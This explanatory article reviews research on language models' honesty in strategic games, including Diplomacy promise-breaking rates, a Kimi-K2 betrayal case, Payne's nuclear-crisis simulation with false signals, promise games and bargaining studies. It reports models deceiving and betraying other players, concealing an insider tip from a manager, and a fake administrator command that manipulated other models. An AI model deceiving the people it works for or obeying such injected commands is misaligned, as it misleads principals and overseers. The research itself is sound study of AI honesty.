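For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, researchers from Good Start Labs, the University of Oxford and elsewhere wrote a program that lets almost any language model play the full game. The program describes the position in text. For each unit, it lists the neighbouring provinces, the nearest foreign units and the nearest supply centres that the player doesn't own, with the shortest route to each. For example, an Italian player with an army in Venice is told that an Austrian fleet in neighbouring Trieste can support or contest moves.

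Each turn has three stages:

1. **Negotiate.** Every model receives the position, the order history, its own goals, its ratings of the other powers and its recent diary entries. All seven write messages at the same time, either to one player or to everyone. The main tests had three rounds of messages per turn.
2. **Write the diary.** Each model privately summarises what the players agreed. It states which moves it intends to make, including any it has promised, and "whether you intend to fulfil them". It also updates its goals and ratings.
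3. **Write the orders.** The model explains its reasoning and gives an order for each unit. If it takes longer than 30 seconds or writes something invalid, the program asks again, and eventually makes the units hold.

According to its instructions, the model won't have the full conversation when it writes its orders, so it may break a promise simply because it left the promise out of its diary.

Unlike in Cicero, nothing in the program pushes the messages, the diary and the orders to agree.

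### How well the models play

To compare models, the researchers had each one play France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters that can run on a good home computer. The games ended in 1925 at the latest. The score is

*Y* + *C* + *B*,

where *Y* is the last year in which France was still alive, *C* is its number of supply centres at that point, and *B* is the number of years left if France won outright. The published scores make sense if years count from 1900. A France that reaches 1925 with ten centres then scores 35, and one that wins in 1920 with 18 centres scores 25 + 18 + 5 = 48.

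The table shows eight of the twelve published scores.

| Model playing France | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 ± 1.0 |

Models that people prefer as chatbots generally did better (correlation 0.65), though the top scores are too close to rank. Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid. These models all date from mid-2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are weak evidence of how well language models can play Diplomacy at the end of 2026.

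OpenAI's o3 stayed on unusually good terms with its neighbours even as it conquered the board. To see whether these friendships held it back, the researchers repeated the test without messages. o3 then beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 when the models could talk. The researchers suggest that o3 had been reluctant to attack its allies. The evidence is thin, because the p-values they report imply a margin of error larger than the change of about 2.5 points in o3's lead.

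### How prompts change the play

By default, the models were too passive. Mistral-Small ordered its units to hold 58.9% of the time, and holding rarely gains anything in Diplomacy. The researchers tried three increasingly aggressive sets of instructions.

The mildest set of instructions told the model to support its own attacks first and its allies' moves second, and reduced the share of holds to 45.8%. Another set, which explained that even failed attacks force enemies to defend, reduced it to 40.8%. The most aggressive set included the line "HOLDS = 0% WIN RATE" and described the units as conquistadors. Holds fell to 24.1%, and two thirds of Mistral-Small's orders were moves. With these instructions, Devstral-Small won nine out of ten games as France, up from three.

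Other changes helped the models write orders that worked. The researchers repeated the list of possible moves in a shorter form, added twelve examples of good orders, and removed the history of earlier orders, which the models had tended to copy.

These results also matter for judging a model's honesty. If a few sentences can turn a passive player into an aggressive one, a model's conduct in one set of games reflects its instructions as well as any tendency of its own. The researchers used simpler instructions to compare scores, but even those gave "world domination" as the goal and told the model to expand aggressively.

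### Promises and broken promises

The researchers measured reliability with two copies of GPT-4o. One picked out promises in the messages, and the other checked whether the player's next orders kept them. They tested four models, with eight games each. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke the smallest share of its promises, 35.2%, and Kimi-K2 broke the largest, 51.2%. The table shows the rates for different kinds of promise.

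| Promise | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3 | Mistral-Small | Kimi-K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out of a conflict | 10.4% | 25.3% | 23.2% | 29.9% |
| Not attack, or protect | 18.9% | 34.1% | 28.7% | 49.3% |
| Join an attack | 59.8% | 62.3% | 78.1% | 61.6% |
| Support a unit or position | 65.8% | 74.4% | 76.0% | 71.8% |

Kimi-K2 also promised joint attacks about twice as often as the other models, and all the models often broke such promises. But this explains little of Kimi-K2's high overall rate of broken promises. If it had made the same mix of promises as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but broken each kind as often as it actually did, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

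The researchers think the models may understand which promises would restrict them most, and break those. But the pattern could also come from mistakes in writing orders. To keep a promise of support, a model has to write a correct order at the right moment, and these models often got support orders wrong. The instructions listed the supports a model could give to its own units, but the model had to work out how to support other players' units itself. The judges counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so they could have counted a failed attempt to help an ally as one too.

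A player can keep a promise to stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, so breaking one is less likely to be a mistake. The models broke 10% to 30% of these promises, and that rate is probably a better estimate of how often they betrayed another player.

The judges are another source of error. When the researchers ran GPT-4o three times on 50 messages with different settings, its answers agreed 84% of the time. This shows that GPT-4o is fairly consistent, but not that it is right, because the researchers didn't compare its answers with those of human judges. Wongkamjan and colleagues found a rate of 1.5% between human players, but they divided broken commitments by all messages, not by promises, so the two sets of rates can't be compared.

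The diary could have helped distinguish betrayal from error. If France promised Germany support and then wrote in its diary that it had no intention of giving it, the promise was false. If France wrote that it would give the support and then ordered something else, it changed its mind or made a mistake. The published rates compare promises only with orders, so they do not distinguish these cases, and neither did the counts of Cicero's broken commitments.

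### A French ultimatum

One case study in *Democratizing Diplomacy* follows Kimi-K2 as France and Devstral-Small as Italy. In autumn 1906, Italy had armies in Tyrolia and Venice. France said they threatened Munich and demanded that Italy pull them back to Trieste and Rome. In return, France offered to move its army from Piedmont to Tuscany and discuss keeping the Alps free of troops. France threatened Italy with "a French boot on your throat" if it refused.

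The deal was bad for Italy because Tuscany is Italian territory next to Rome. Italy accepted and did everything France had asked. In spring 1908, France used the army in Tuscany to invade. France wrote in its diary that the army was well placed to threaten Italy and that moving it to Rome would disrupt Italy's southern holdings.

The diary shows that France attacked deliberately in 1908, but not that it was planning the attack in 1906. France may have made the agreement sincerely and later noticed an opportunity. When counting broken promises, the judge checked only the next set of orders, so it would probably have recorded France's promise as kept.

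Against a stronger opponent, Kimi-K2 behaved very differently. Playing Turkey, it gave up Constantinople to o3's Russia in return for a ceasefire, although it could have defended itself. Russia then took Ankara too. When Russia eliminated it, Turkey accepted defeat politely and passed on information about Italy's plans. The researchers see this as a sign that the model adapts to its opponent's strength. The evidence is one game of each kind, with a different country and position in each, so this is only a possibility.

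Language models that are easily misled may be as much of a problem as those willing to mislead. In a separate experiment, the researchers set up a position in which six copies of Mistral-Small all treated Turkey as an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to win them over by a specified method. Lying and apologising worked much better than reasoning or appealing to fairness and empathy.

The researchers also let Turkey send a fake administrator command ordering the recipient to obey and answer "Yes, my liege". This changed the other players' ratings about as often as the best of the other methods, but moved them more than twice as far. Human Diplomacy players would not take such a message seriously. Mistral-Small seems to have trusted anything that looked like an instruction, whereas DeepMind's honest negotiators trusted contracts because they were programmed to. The researchers tested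 no other model as the target, so newer models may resist better.

### How models and people negotiate

Counting promises leaves out most of what players say. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, sorted messages into eight tactics, grouped by Aristotle's three means of persuasion:

- **Credibility:** discussing plans for moves, and sharing information about other players.
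- **Logic:** giving reasons for past or future moves.
- **Emotion:** building rapport, apologising, paying compliments, offering reassurance and expressing personal thoughts.

One message can use several tactics, and paid online workers had disagreed about how to label them, so Li and colleagues used a language model. They compared its labels with those of three experts, all co-authors, on 128 messages. Definitions and examples in the prompt mattered more than the choice of model. Qwen3-8B matched the experts best, and agreed with them more than the online workers had. It recognised apologies and compliments easily, but had more trouble with personal thoughts.

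Li and colleagues then had Qwen3-8B label the messages from about 4,000 games between people. Players who used any of the eight tactics tended to gain more supply centres that year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation with gains, at 0.24, followed by rapport at 0.20. Even the stronger of these accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains (0.24² ≈ 0.06). A program that used the tactics and message length to predict whether a player would gain centres was right about 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

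Eventual winners also used more of these tactics than losers throughout the game, even when both had the same number of centres. Good negotiation may win games, but success could also lead to more negotiation, because a player with willing allies has more moves to discuss and more reason to be friendly. Games between agents can test such questions directly. When Wongkamjan and colleagues replaced Cicero's messages with random ones from old games, its results hardly changed.

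To compare models with people, Li and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from human games and had three language models write the next reply. For each tactic, they calculated how often people and models used it per sentence. If *h*ᵢ is the human rate for tactic *i* and *m*ᵢ is the model's, one measure of the difference is

√[(*m*₁ − *h*₁)² + … + (*m*₈ − *h*₈)²].

Magistral, with 24 billion parameters, most closely resembled people. An eight-billion-parameter version of Llama that had learned from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 differed most from them, especially in discussing moves and sharing information. Li and colleagues suspect that training focused on mathematics and programming had done little to improve its negotiation. All three models had trouble matching people's use of reassurance and personal thoughts.

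Training the models on 18,420 human messages from successful turns made them sound more like people, especially in their rapport, compliments and apologies. Li and colleagues didn't test whether this helped the models win. The models were also small and wrote only single replies, so the experiment doesn't show how a leading model manages an alliance over a whole game.

### Saying one thing and doing another in a nuclear crisis

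Newer models have played a different game that records intentions more precisely. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action from the same list of options, which ran from surrender to full nuclear war. The signal and the action didn't have to match.

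Cicero could honestly promise to stay out of Burgundy and change its plan a minute later, so a broken promise in Diplomacy was not necessarily a lie. In Payne's simulation, the model chooses its signal and action together, so when it sends a false signal, it is already planning to do something else.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signaled 72% to 75% of the time, and Gemini did so 50% of the time. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time in minor confrontations, but once the crisis reached nuclear levels, it usually went further than it had announced. Payne's *Shall we play a game?* (2026), a summary for general readers, quotes Claude's private reasoning before one such move. Claude expected its opponent to count on its restraint, and wrote that "this dramatic escalation exploits that miscalculation".

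DeepMind's Learned Deviator also kept its contracts until a breach was worth the risk, but Kramár and colleagues wrote and tuned that strategy. Nobody gave Claude a rule for when to send false signals, though the simulation had it submit signals and actions separately, which made it clear that the two could differ.

Deadlines also changed the models' conduct. GPT-5.2 was restrained in crises without a fixed end and lost all four of those games against the other models. With a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. This fits the reasoning about repeated games that a player has less reason to protect its reputation as the end approaches. But each deadline belonged to a particular scenario, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

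One of Payne's main examples of deception is weaker than it looks. GPT-5.2 had built a reputation for empty threats, and on turn 18 it signalled an escalation but did very little. On turn 19 it signalled level 725 and chose level 725, but the simulation, which sometimes replaces an action with a more extreme one to represent accidents, raised the action to level 1,000, full nuclear war. The record therefore shows a mismatch between signal and action that the model did not choose. Gemini had predicted a conventional attack because it no longer believed GPT-5.2's threats, even though this signal was true. If the published match rates also use actions after accidents, they slightly overstate how often the models misled each other.

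The two sides also seem to choose their signals and actions at the same time, so a signal can't influence the opponent's move on that turn, only what the opponent expects later. In Diplomacy, players talk before they write their orders, so they can use a false promise on the same turn.

The models were poor at making peace. They could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any. In Diplomacy, by contrast, o3 and Kimi-K2 could trade territory for a ceasefire, even if it didn't last.

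### Promises and bargains in simpler games

Payne's simulation shows that models sometimes mislead each other, but it is too complicated to show exactly what they gain by doing so. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues used six simple games in which the effect of breaking a promise can be calculated. They told a model what it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked what it would actually do.

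In one game, three players have five tokens each and can put some into a common pool. The program multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally, so each token a player contributes returns only half a token to that player. A player who announces three tokens but contributes none keeps those three and receives 1.5 fewer from the pool, for a net gain of 1.5. The other two players lose 1.5 each.

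Some broken promises harm no one. In another game, one volunteer is enough to save the group from a loss, so if two players have announced that they will volunteer, one can withdraw without harming the other. Shi and colleagues therefore recorded whether a breach helped the player who broke the promise and whether it hurt the group.

Across nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, players departed from their announcements in 56.6% of situations. They did so 72.9% of the time when a breach could help them without hurting the group, and 38.4% of the time when it could help them only at the group's expense. This suggests that most of the models gave some weight to the others' interests, although the two kinds of opportunity arose in different games.

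In most of their explanations, the models barely acknowledged that they were breaking a promise. Shi and colleagues conclude that thoughtless pursuit of the best payoff is more common than deliberate deceit. If so, a monitor that searches a model's reasoning for words like "betray" would miss most broken promises. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the promise without mentioning it.

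Shi and colleagues assigned these promises to the models so that every model would face the same situations. They argue that a model willing to break an assigned promise would probably break its own as well. It is just as plausible that such a model would keep its own promises, since it may not treat a promise someone else made in its name as binding. The 56.6% is therefore better evidence of how models pursue a payoff than of whether they keep promises they made themselves.

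Models also don't always use an advantage over their partners. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, bargained as buyers and sellers, and sometimes only one side was fully informed. With every model, the informed side did worse, whether it was the buyer or the seller, although economic theory predicts that it will do better. The informed models may have been too honest to exploit what they knew, or they may have bargained badly.

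Clearly separating talk from commitment would make such results easier to interpret. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), from Yale University, describes a simulator in which models chat in ordinary language but make binding offers through a separate channel. Like DeepMind's contracts, these offers have an exact meaning, so researchers can compare them with what the models said in the chat.

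### Whether lying in a game predicts lying elsewhere

Diplomacy permits lying, and people who betray their allies in the game can be honest at work. A language model might likewise treat deception as part of the game, in which case its broken promises would be weak evidence of how it would behave as someone's assistant or negotiator.

The instructions in these experiments support this objection. *Democratizing Diplomacy* asked models to conquer the board and to note whether they would keep their agreements. Shi and colleagues told their models that they were in a strategic game and must maximise their outcome. A player who follows that instruction in the token game will break every promise to contribute. *When Agents Lie* found that a model's honesty could vary greatly between games, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed tendency to lie.

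Language models also sometimes deceive when no game permits it. In Shkolnikov's insider-trading experiment, both models were more inclined to conceal the tip from a manager who didn't already know about it, although that situation clearly calls for honesty. The scenario was invented, and the models may have recognised this, but it was set in a workplace rather than a game.

Models may also carry some habits from one game to another. In an earlier study, Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros examined almost 32,000 decisions in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Google's Gemini was ruthless, OpenAI's models cooperated even when opponents took advantage of them, and Claude was flexible. Payne sees much the same behavior in the nuclear crises, although those models were a generation newer. GPT-5.2's sudden aggression under deadlines fits this pattern less well.

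The studies give mixed results. Gemini 3 Flash's actions matched its signals least often in Payne's crises, and it broke the highest share of its announcements, 68.2%, in the games of Shi and colleagues. But its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the most reliable of the four models in Diplomacy. The difference may come from the new version or from the different games. Testing the same version of several models in both Diplomacy and ordinary work would show whether models that betray more allies also mislead more colleagues.

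Such tests can now use real trades instead of invented situations. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude agents bought and sold belongings on behalf of employees in December 2025, making 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), agents traded real books for their owners. The company then repeated the trading many times with different models and instructions, and found that the choice of model affected negotiating results more than the instructions did. This finding concerns bargaining rather than honesty, but the same method could measure whether instructions to be honest affect agents' honesty more than the choice of model does.
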